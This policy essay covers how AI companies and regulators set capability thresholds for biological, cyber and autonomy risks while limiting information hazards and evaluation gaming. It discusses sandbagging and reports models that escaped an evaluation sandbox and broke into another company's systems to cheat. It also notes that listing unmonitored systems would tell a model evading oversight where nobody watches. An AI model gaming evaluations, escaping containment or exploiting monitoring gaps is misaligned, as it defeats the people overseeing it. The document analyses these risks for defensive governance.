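# Setting dangerous AI capability thresholds in an open process without guiding attackers

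## What capability thresholds are, and how publishing them could do harm

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system requires defined safeguards, closer scrutiny or a halt. Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, write these thresholds into their safety policies, and governments have begun to set some too. The thresholds mostly cover abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and autonomous action, including AI doing AI research. When a company finds that a new model has crossed a threshold, its policy typically requires it to strengthen its protections before release, and sometimes to stop.

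Many people outside the AI companies want a say in where capability thresholds are set. But publishing a precise account of what makes a model dangerous could show someone planning an attack which routes to harm worry experts most. It could also show a developer, or the model itself, how to pass the test without the model becoming any safer.

### Four kinds of line

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a capability threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability". A model reaching that level signals that risk has risen under the existing safeguards and that they need an upgrade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this definition and one of Anthropic's examples, a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The example describes only what a model can do, so readers have to infer the harm.

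A risk threshold is defined directly by the probability and severity of a harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of economic damage.

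Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained using more than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing "systemic risk". It requires their developers to evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

A red line is stricter than any of these, because no safeguard makes crossing it acceptable. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign with more than 300 prominent signatories, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". One example it gives is giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the campaign's workshops converged on six domains, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and the safety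 of children. It also notes that a regulator can test for a banned capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it.

People in the field mix these terms up. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI has called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". Many people also say "red line" for a level of capability that would be acceptable with better protections.

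Companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, although risk is what everyone cares about. Koessler and colleagues explain why by treating training compute and capabilities as proxies for risk. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Risk itself is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Capabilities are easier to estimate than risk and more closely related to harm than compute. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then tracing the pathways from a model's abilities to actual harm, and finally setting the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would pass the limit. Because risk estimates are poor, they want them to inform the choice of threshold without dictating it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI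 Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's association, settles on capability thresholds for much the same reasons.

How dangerous an ability is also depends on who gains it. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a task over the tools that person already had. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno explains that actors start with different resources, such as money, training or equipment, so the same model can help one group a great deal and another hardly at all. Measured uplift also depends heavily on the task. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. He also cites a trial in which 153 participants did the laboratory work itself, and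 mid-2025 models made no significant difference to their performance. A threshold based on the first kind of test would therefore be reached well before one based on the second.

If the baseline of tools a person already has includes rivals' models, each company can call its own contribution small. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

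### Who draws the lines now

AI companies mostly set the thresholds themselves. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks stating when severe risks would become "intolerable". According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds. They would define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". These promises were voluntary. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

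Such frameworks have since become more common. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. So the practice has had some effect on releases, even where no law required it.

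Legal rules are developing slowly. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code covers how developers of models with systemic risk identify, assess, mitigate and report the dangers. California has passed SB 53. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU rules, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all leave the methods of assessment largely undefined. The EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts have no consensus on what that is, so a company with a duty to assess risk can still choose its own method.

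The most obvious objection to this arrangement is conflict of interest, because a company that sets the threshold, runs the test and sells the model gains from every lenient judgement. Koessler and colleagues warn that it can exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Outsiders also struggle to check the reasoning. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, faulted OpenAI for not explaining how it had defined its thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic speed-up in AI progress includes a fairly precise number, but finds no account of how the company would measure it.

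Another objection is that no single group has all the relevant knowledge. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. Many biologists and network defenders also have relevant expertise but work for neither.

Legitimacy also matters, because deciding how much risk to accept means deciding how to value human lives and future generations, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to make those decisions. Even the Frontier Model Forum wants risk thresholds to come out of a discussion among stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable" and asked for common baselines for frontier systems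 with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Addressing these complaints requires different amounts of openness. An independent evaluator could deal with the conflict of interest in private, and a vetted panel could supply most of the missing expertise. Only legitimacy requires involving the public, and it requires the least hazardous detail, because people can judge how large a chance of mass death is tolerable without knowing how the deaths would happen.

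### Degrees of openness

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a threshold to be set in a closed process. The director of the National Security Agency determines how much cyber ability makes a system a "covered frontier model" through classified benchmarking, in which the public has no part. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

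The next step up is publication alone, the Seoul model, in which anyone can read the framework but the company need not listen to them. With public comment, an authority publishes a draft and takes written responses before it decides. Expert panels let selected outsiders help shape the substance. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes one variant, a roundtable with morning plenaries followed by closed-door sessions on "measurable and enforceable" red-line thresholds. Open drafting lets outsiders propose and amend the text itself over successive versions. Crowdsourced test-writing goes furthest, since strangers write the questions and tasks used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

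A process counts as open if people outside the regulated firms and the government can contribute to it, so public comment is the minimum that qualifies. The danger does not rise steadily with openness, though. A closed panel gives outsiders more influence than a published framework does but reveals less to the public. A call for test questions can bring in hazardous material from unvetted contributors, even if the organisers publish none of it.

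### Information hazards and hazard maps

The vocabulary for this kind of danger comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards partly by the kind of information being spread. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that something is possible can be nearly as useful.

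The third type, attention hazard, arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for those that would work best. A defender who focuses discussion on the worst vulnerabilities does part of that search for the adversary, who gains more the better the defender's judgement is. A clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can have the same effect, since an adversary may infer that whatever people are hiding must be valuable.

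A capability threshold need not contain any data, and its general ideas are often familiar. But it can hardly avoid the hazard of drawing attention to certain capabilities, because its purpose is to single out the ones that matter. How serious this hazard is remains an open question. Bostrom catalogued these risks but expressly declined to weigh them against the benefits of information, so his typology is not by itself an argument for secrecy.

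His point about searching does help explain why a collection can do more damage than its parts. A hazard map is a compiled text that shows an attacker which routes to harm exist, which are most feasible or which are unguarded, though every fact in it may come from a library. US secrecy law covers this case. Section 1.7(e) of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets the government classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standards for classification and is "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

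Some people who apply the principle have criticised it. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, written for the US Department of Energy well before the 2009 order, argued that a bare compilation of unclassified facts should stay unclassified because an adversary could collect the same facts. If the compilation is secret, he argued, at least one of the facts was already secret and had been misjudged. In his view, this holds even if the compiler put in a great deal of labour. He treated compilations differently when the compiler adds substance, for instance by using expert judgement to select the items or by commenting on them. He also quoted guidance from the US nuclear regulator that a compilation's completeness, or its status as an official evaluation, may itself be classified.

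Bostrom and Quist differ on bare lists. Bostrom counts sparing an adversary the search as part of the harm, while Quist applies a stricter test. Quist's test is probably the better one, since software can now gather public facts in minutes. But a threshold document is seldom a bare list. Specialists choose its contents and rank the dangers, and an authority endorses the result, so it can count as harmful even under Quist's test. Musheno recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the bottleneck the model removes. This is sound advice for measuring uplift, but posting those details online for every serious threat would also give attackers a guide. Musheno therefore wants developers to disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions that enable misuse.

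### Helping attackers and helping the tested party

Publishing carries two dangers. One is misuse, in which a published detail helps someone cause harm. The other is gaming, which means meeting the letter of a criterion while defeating its purpose. A low score is the good result on a test for dangerous abilities, so one form of gaming is sandbagging, in which the developer or the model itself deliberately makes the model score below its true ability.

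Publishing a compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, can help developers evade it, even though a would-be attacker learns nothing from the figure. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some experts objected that compute thresholds are "gameable", while others praised them as easy to measure and to verify from outside. A developer can stop training just below the threshold and improve the model in other ways. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers.

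Conversely, revealing that a route to harm is unguarded helps an attacker but not a developer who wants a better score. Publishing a hazardous test question with its answer helps both.

A vague threshold is somewhat harder to game, but nobody can enforce it. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines partly for this reason. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A threshold can be gamed where it diverges from the risk it is meant to track.

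Models can also get information that helps them cheat on an evaluation when that information hasn't been published. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Musheno, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

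The two dangers also require secrecy from different people. Details that would help attackers must be kept from the public, but the developer may well need them to know what to guard against. Test items must be kept from the developer and out of the model's training data, which in practice means keeping even harmless ones off the open internet.

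## Decide how much detail the public text carries

Whoever drafts a threshold has to decide phrase by phrase what the public may read, because a single threshold can contain some details that no attacker could use and others that would save an attacker months of work. A fully specified threshold has seven parts, which differ greatly in who benefits from reading them.

| Part of the threshold | What a defender gains from seeing it | What an attacker gains |
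|---|---|---|
| Domain, such as biology or cyber | Knows which experts and agencies to involve | Almost nothing, if the domain is broad |
| Actor helped | Knows whom the safeguards have to stop | Almost nothing, since attackers know their own skills |
| Kind of help | Knows which model behaviour to test and restrict | Little from a broad description, a good deal from the name of a particular obstacle |
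| Severity of outcome | Can argue about how much harm is tolerable | Almost nothing |
| Test | Can check that it measures the right ability | Little from the method, possibly a lot from the questions and answers |
| Pass mark | Can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold | Nothing, though a developer learns how low to score |
| Known gaps in defences | Can close them, if that is the defender's job | A choice of where to strike |

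The kind of help an AI system gives is the hardest detail to handle in a public threshold, because it is safe to describe only in broad terms. Suppose a bakers' guild wanted to warn its members about an AI system that helps amateurs make croissants. The guild could say that much without teaching amateurs anything. If it added that the system helps them keep the butter cold while they fold the dough, amateurs would learn what they had been doing wrong. A biology threshold can likewise refer to expertise that novices lack without saying which expertise matters most.

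Information about gaps in defences is useful mainly to the few people who can close them. For example, under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to harm from new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives an idea of how much a company can say in public. Google recommends a level of protection against theft for models with dangerous biological abilities, partly because defences against "certain" threats are hard to build, but it doesn't name those threats.

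### How the companies word their thresholds

Companies largely use the same threshold for biology, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses it if the model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources they could use. The Forum concedes that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so each developer must judge for itself and outsiders struggle to compare the results.

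The comparison also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google's baseline excludes generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps the bar from rising whenever a rival releases something better, which partly addresses Koessler and colleagues' worry about companies that call their own contribution small. The Forum warns that a fixed year may prove too rigid in the long run. An attacker learns nothing from the choice of baseline, so a drafter can publish it.

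OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. In the wording reproduced by the Frontier Model Forum for biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole engineering process without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment.

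Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones. Its threshold for known weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Footnotes define the threshold for new weapons in unusually exact terms. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to create a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The world-leading specialists number in the hundreds or so.

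Google covers the same subject in one sentence, which describes a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in "reference scenarios", resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google introduced a lower level in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe.

Anthropic's wording is the most specific of the three, but it helps an attacker no more than Google's does, because all the added detail concerns people, money and the scale of the disaster rather than method. A drafter can therefore be much more exact than Google without making the text more dangerous.

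The companies differ more on cyber. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. Google asks whether a model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause extra expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI does not list the systems. A list would settle arguments about what "hardened" means, but it would also suggest targets to attackers.

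For autonomy, all three companies' thresholds depend mainly on how far AI could take over AI research. According to the text quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if its impact, relative to 2024, equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model reaches Google's highest level if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic and Google also have thresholds for models that could undermine human oversight.

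Anthropic revised the automation threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, it decided that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. The difficulty is with measurement, since these definitions do not help anyone plan an attack and there is no safety reason to leave them vague.

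METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has a simpler measure of autonomy. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its newer, harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. An attacker who reads this learns that the best models can complete long software tasks alone, which any paying customer could find out by trying one, but learns nothing about what to attack or how.

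The time horizon has drawbacks as the basis for a threshold. The tasks largely involve software, so a long horizon does not show that a model is dangerous in biology. Succeeding half the time is also far from reliable. And the horizon rises so fast that anyone who sets a threshold in hours would have to review it often.

### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

Tests for biological weapons need far more content than a time horizon, which is easy to publish because it has so little. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) had to decide how much of their test content to print in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. The team, from two private companies, wanted a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. The pilot version covers only bacterial weapons.

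They organised it as a hierarchy. The top level consists of categories, the broad areas of activity that make up an attack. Each category contains elements, and each element contains tasks, the specific things an attacker would need or want to do. The next level down consists of queries, the questions an attacker might ask to complete a task, and the lowest consists of prompts, the exact text a tester types into a model.

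The questions are arranged in a hierarchy because results from a long, unsorted list can be misleading. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails three quarters of the questions on background know-how, but whose correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. A tester who looks only at the total score would call that model weak. Grouping the questions by task lets the tester see that the model does well on that one task.

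The team drafted a rough outline from the existing literature. Ten biosecurity experts, whose past and present employers include the FBI and the White House science office, then corrected it. The corrected outline had 9 categories and 27 elements. The same experts listed the tasks, which numbered 117 after the team merged duplicates. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful, noted whether it applied to every kind of plot, and estimated how much an AI model could help with it, on a scale from "None" to "Extensive".

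Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote 2,991 queries. The non-experts, mostly at the level of a good graduate student, were included to ask what an attacker without much training would ask. At least three people worked on each task, and five on those where the experts thought AI could help most. The researchers removed queries that made no sense or that an ordinary search could answer, merged those that overlapped, and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361 queries.

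Ackerman and colleagues explain in the main text that they made the categories and elements public because they consider them abstract enough to add nothing of substance to the published literature. They restrict the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it could give an attacker a step-by-step "blueprint". They also use the word "blueprint" to recommend the whole structure to readers. Both uses are fair, because covering everything an attacker has to accomplish makes the test better and also makes it a more useful guide for an attacker.

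The line between elements and tasks looks about right. Elements are like chapter headings in a textbook on the subject. The task list adds order, completeness and the experts' labels, which may well be more dangerous than the tasks themselves. A patient attacker could assemble many of the tasks from public reading, but could not easily get ten specialists to say which ones he can skip and where an AI model would help him most. Even Quist, who thought bare compilations of public facts should stay public, made an exception for compilers who add expert judgement.

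But cutting by level alone treats every category as equally sensitive, and the team concluded from an information hazard review that they are not. An appendix to the paper prints the elements of only the first five categories. According to a note there, the team withheld the details of the other four from public versions after the review, but people with a record of AI safety work can ask for them. By the paper's count, the public gets 16 of the 27 elements.

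The rest of the paper does not follow this decision. Its tables of examples name elements from two of the four withheld categories, and one table prints sample tasks from a withheld category along with the experts' ratings of how much AI could help. The main text still describes all the elements as safe to publish. Perhaps the review came late and nobody updated the rest of the draft. The harm is probably small, since a few examples don't reveal the order of the tasks or the full set. Still, if the review was right, the examples should have been removed too. Otherwise, as the main text implies, all the elements were safe to publish, and critics were prevented from examining eleven of them for no benefit. Anyone running a similar process should have the hazard reviewers read the finished document, including its examples and tables, after the last edit.

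Withholding the tasks also prevents outside critics, who are good at spotting omissions, from noticing that a task is missing. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on the project has ever planned a biological attack, so real attackers might think of routes that the experts missed. Withholding the tasks still seems justified here, because vetted reviewers can do most of the checking for omissions.

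### Lists and functional descriptions

Anyone, including an attacker, can see what a published list omits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a list with a functional description. Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless someone intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. Separately, three public schedules list particular chemicals that member states must declare and open to inspection.

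The Soviet Union secretly developed a family of nerve agents known as Novichok, which were not listed in the schedules. In March 2018, attackers used one of them in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Member states agreed in November 2019 to add the agents, the first time they had extended the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020.

Using Novichok as a weapon had been illegal throughout, because the definition in Article II never depended on a list. But while the agents were missing from the schedules, states had no routine duty to declare them or accept inspections of them. For more than twenty years, anybody who knew of the agents could see that the schedules omitted them. Adding them also had a drawback, because any reader could then infer that governments considered these agents worth controlling.

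Drafters of AI thresholds can divide the work in the same way. The binding public text should describe a function, such as replacing a scarce specialist, so that it covers dangers nobody has thought of yet. Testers still need lists, but they can keep them private and update them without revealing what was missing. It also helps to write the lists in fairly functional terms. Ackerman and colleagues asked their experts for tasks that would remain valid for at least five years, and told the query writers not to tie questions to a particular agent. Lists written that way stay useful for longer and reveal less if they leak.

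### Whether abstract wording can bind anyone

One objection to functional wording is that a company can interpret it however it likes, and there is decent evidence for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in 2025, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. California's SB 53 may not help, because although it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

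OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is evidence for the other side. The company's Critical threshold for cyber uses the words "many" and "hardened" without giving a number for either. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached this threshold. It tightened security, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold.

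On 18 August, between those two announcements, the company disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these pauses to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold was not the only reason for them.

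So an abstract threshold can lead to expensive precautions. It probably worked because OpenAI acted when it could not rule the capability out, without waiting for proof. Under that rule, doubt about what "many" means favours caution. But OpenAI itself decided whether the threshold was met, and the wording would not have stopped a less willing company from deciding that Astra had attacked too few systems to count. The episode is therefore good evidence that abstract wording can guide a company that wants guidance, but only weak evidence that it can restrain other companies.

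Anthropic built a similar burden of proof into its policy in 2024, when it replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. It made the change because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and its most accurate tests kept changing. Under the current policy, developers above a threshold should present a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally or unconditionally. "Strong", like "severe", can also be interpreted in many ways. Anthropic thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which arguments are adequate.

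Drafters can remove some vagueness without putting anyone at risk. They can replace "severe" with "comparable to COVID-19", and "well-resourced" with a sum of money and a level of training. They can also specify a cost ratio or a baseline year. Only the phrases about method have to stay abstract, and for those the text needs to say who carries the burden of proof and appoint a judge other than the developer.

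### One threshold at three levels of detail

The draft below concerns autonomous software work, a subject in which even the full version is harmless to print. All the figures are placeholders. The shortest version might read:

> An AI system reaches this threshold when it can complete, without human help, software projects that would take a skilled professional several weeks.

That is enough for a public argument about whether several weeks is the right place for the threshold. Two testers could easily disagree about whether a given system had reached it, though, so a second version adds the parts that cost nothing to reveal:

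> The system reaches the threshold when it completes at least half of a set of projects that each took experienced professionals about 100 hours. It has the same tools they had and no human help. The developer must show that the system is below the threshold. If the results leave room for doubt, the threshold counts as reached, and the developer must monitor the system for unauthorised actions before anyone uses it.

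An outsider could hold a developer to this version, and still could not prepare a system for any particular project. The third version is an annex for the people who run the test and the people responsible for the safeguards:

> The set contains forty projects. Project 17 asks the system to move a library's loan records into a new database without losing any. A project counts as complete when the hidden checks pass and a reviewer would accept the code. Monitoring does not yet cover these internal systems: [names].

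The library project is safe to print here, but a developer who saw it could train a model for it. An intruder, or a model trying to avoid oversight, would learn from the names in the brackets where nobody is watching. For a biology threshold, the annex would hold the equivalent of the 117 tasks and their labels.

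## Judge whether a detail is too dangerous to publish

Dividing a threshold into parts settles most of its wording. A few phrases will stay in dispute, usually ones about the kind of help a model gives or the gaps in defences, and somebody has to decide whether to publish each one. Biologists have argued over such decisions for more than twenty years, and the most useful advice comes from their field.

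*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends that researchers try to predict which work will produce hazardous information before anyone does that work, consider how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and release it in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. The paper argues against treating every case as a choice between openness and secrecy, because the danger depends on who receives the information. For example, a fact that helps a rogue state may be useless to a lone terrorist.

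*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) turns similar ideas into a 26-question form for a biosecurity centre at RAND, the US research organisation. The form takes about an hour and a half, and researchers fill it in early in a project and again before they publish. That suits a whole research project, but a drafter checking a single phrase needs something shorter.

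### Six questions about a detail

1. Is it new? The comparison is with what a potential misuser could already find easily. Lewis and colleagues point out that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, easily discovered facts are fairly safe to share, because those attackers probably have them. If there are many unsophisticated ones, even an easy fact can be risky, since a lot of them would never have found it on their own.
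2. Is it specific? Naming an obstacle or a target is riskier than naming a field. Lewis and colleagues compare an attack to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and any one piece matters less while many others are missing.
3. Whom does it help? The drafter should write down who would act on the detail, on both sides, and what each of them lacks now. Information is especially hazardous when it can stand in for something an attacker is short of, such as money or skill.
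4. Can the weakness be fixed? Software makers can often patch a flaw within weeks, so a short delay before publication costs little. Nobody can patch the human immune system.
5. Can publication be undone? It almost never can, whereas a drafter can release a withheld detail next year. The hazard may also grow after publication, for instance if a necessary technique becomes much cheaper.
6. Who needs it? If twenty people need the detail, the drafter can send it to those twenty.

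Most phrases are clearly safe to publish. An attacker learns nothing new, for example, from Anthropic's comparison of a weapon's damage with COVID-19. But suppose an expert reviewer says which stage of a plot defeats nearly all amateurs. That remark belongs in the restricted annex. It is specific, and it may be new to amateurs, who would gain the most from it. The risk of publishing it has no quick fix, the remark can't be withdrawn once it is out, and only the people who build the tests and safeguards need it.

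These questions should be asked before a draft circulates. Lewis and colleagues share Bostrom's worry that trying to hide something late draws attention to it. In a process with public comment, deleting a phrase between drafts will alert the people most likely to misuse it.

### Comparing harm added with harm prevented

Sometimes the answers point in different directions, as when a detail would help defenders and attackers alike. It then helps to write the comparison as a sum, even a rough one:

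> Expected harm added = rise in the yearly probability of an attack × deaths if the attack happens
>
> Expected harm prevented = deaths a year that defenders avert because they have the detail

Publishing a detail is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose publishing raises the yearly probability of an attack by one in a million, and the attack would kill a million people. That adds one expected death a year. Suppose also that hospitals and laboratories use the detail to prepare, which saves five lives a year on average. The expected net benefit of publishing is then four lives a year. The figures in this example are invented.

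Publishing also has to do more good than telling only the defenders who need to know. Suppose telling them privately would save 4.5 of the five lives, and the chance of a leak would create 1% of the danger of publishing. Telling them privately is then slightly better, with a net gain of 4.49 lives compared with four.

The one-in-a-million figure is the weak point because nobody can estimate it well. The table shows the result if the true figure is 100 times lower or higher.

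| True rise in yearly attack probability | Net lives saved a year by publishing | Net lives saved a year by telling selected defenders |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 4.99 | 4.5 |
| One in a million | 4 | 4.49 |
| One in 10,000 | −95 | 3.5 |

If the danger was overestimated by a factor of 100, publishing saves about half a life a year more than telling only selected defenders. If it was underestimated by the same factor, publishing leads to the loss of 95 lives a year, while telling selected defenders still saves some. Someone who doesn't know which row applies has a good reason to choose the option that does reasonably well in every row.

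Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, and the same numbers show why. A drafter who considers the three rows equally likely should expect publication to add about 34 deaths a year, because the worst row dominates the average. But if the estimate of five lives saved is just as uncertain, its average rises by the same factor, to about 168, and publishing looks attractive again. So uncertainty favours caution only when the harm is harder to estimate than the benefit. That is probably usual for a threshold document, where one more detail adds a modest and fairly predictable benefit. It is less clear for research on a natural disease that might itself kill millions.

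The risk and benefit of publishing a detail also depend on how soon others would find it on their own. If attackers would work it out in three years, publishing it adds only three years of extra risk. Likewise, publishing it helps defenders only until they would have discovered it themselves.

Atanda and colleagues use scores instead of probabilities. Researchers rate likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a five-by-five grid turns the two ratings into one of four outcomes: publish freely, publish without the methods or sensitive data, share the results only with people who need them, or don't do the research. For example, if a project scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, researchers could publish the results without the methods.

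The grid is quick and makes decisions easy to compare, but it fails for rare catastrophes. All three probabilities in the table above would get the lowest likelihood score, even though they lead to opposite decisions. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid can lump together probabilities of 0.01% and 1%, and they recommend calculating expected harm directly for unlikely but severe events. Drafters could use the grid for routine cases and calculate expected harm for anything that might cause mass deaths.

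### What happened after earlier warnings and publications

The clearest evidence that a warning can inspire an attacker is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent to the group's military chief in April 1999. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological and chemical weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, kept worrying aloud that such weapons were easy to make from ordinary materials. The two men started a weapons programme the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

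Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to a Japanese cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Zawahiri's own account deserves more weight, though it can't show that he would never have had the idea otherwise.

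The programme failed. Its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money. His successor had to abandon the laboratory after the US-led intervention in Afghanistan in late 2001. Atanda and colleagues write that al-Zawahiri replicated methods from scientific journals, but in the message quoted by Pita and Gunaratna he only lists some articles, asks the military chief to find somebody who can get them, and says that hiring a specialist would be the fastest route. So the episode is good evidence for what Bostrom called an attention hazard, but it gives little reason to think that published details brought anyone closer to a weapon.

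It also suggests that tone matters, because al-Zawahiri noticed the claim that the weapons were easy to make. A biology threshold comes close to repeating that claim, since it concerns AI systems that make weapons easier for amateurs to build. *Anonymous answers*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects the views of eleven biosecurity experts. One objects to colleagues telling "the sexy version of the story" and would rather explain that such projects are slow and expensive, and that whoever tries one will probably get caught. A threshold document can include a sentence saying this with no downside.

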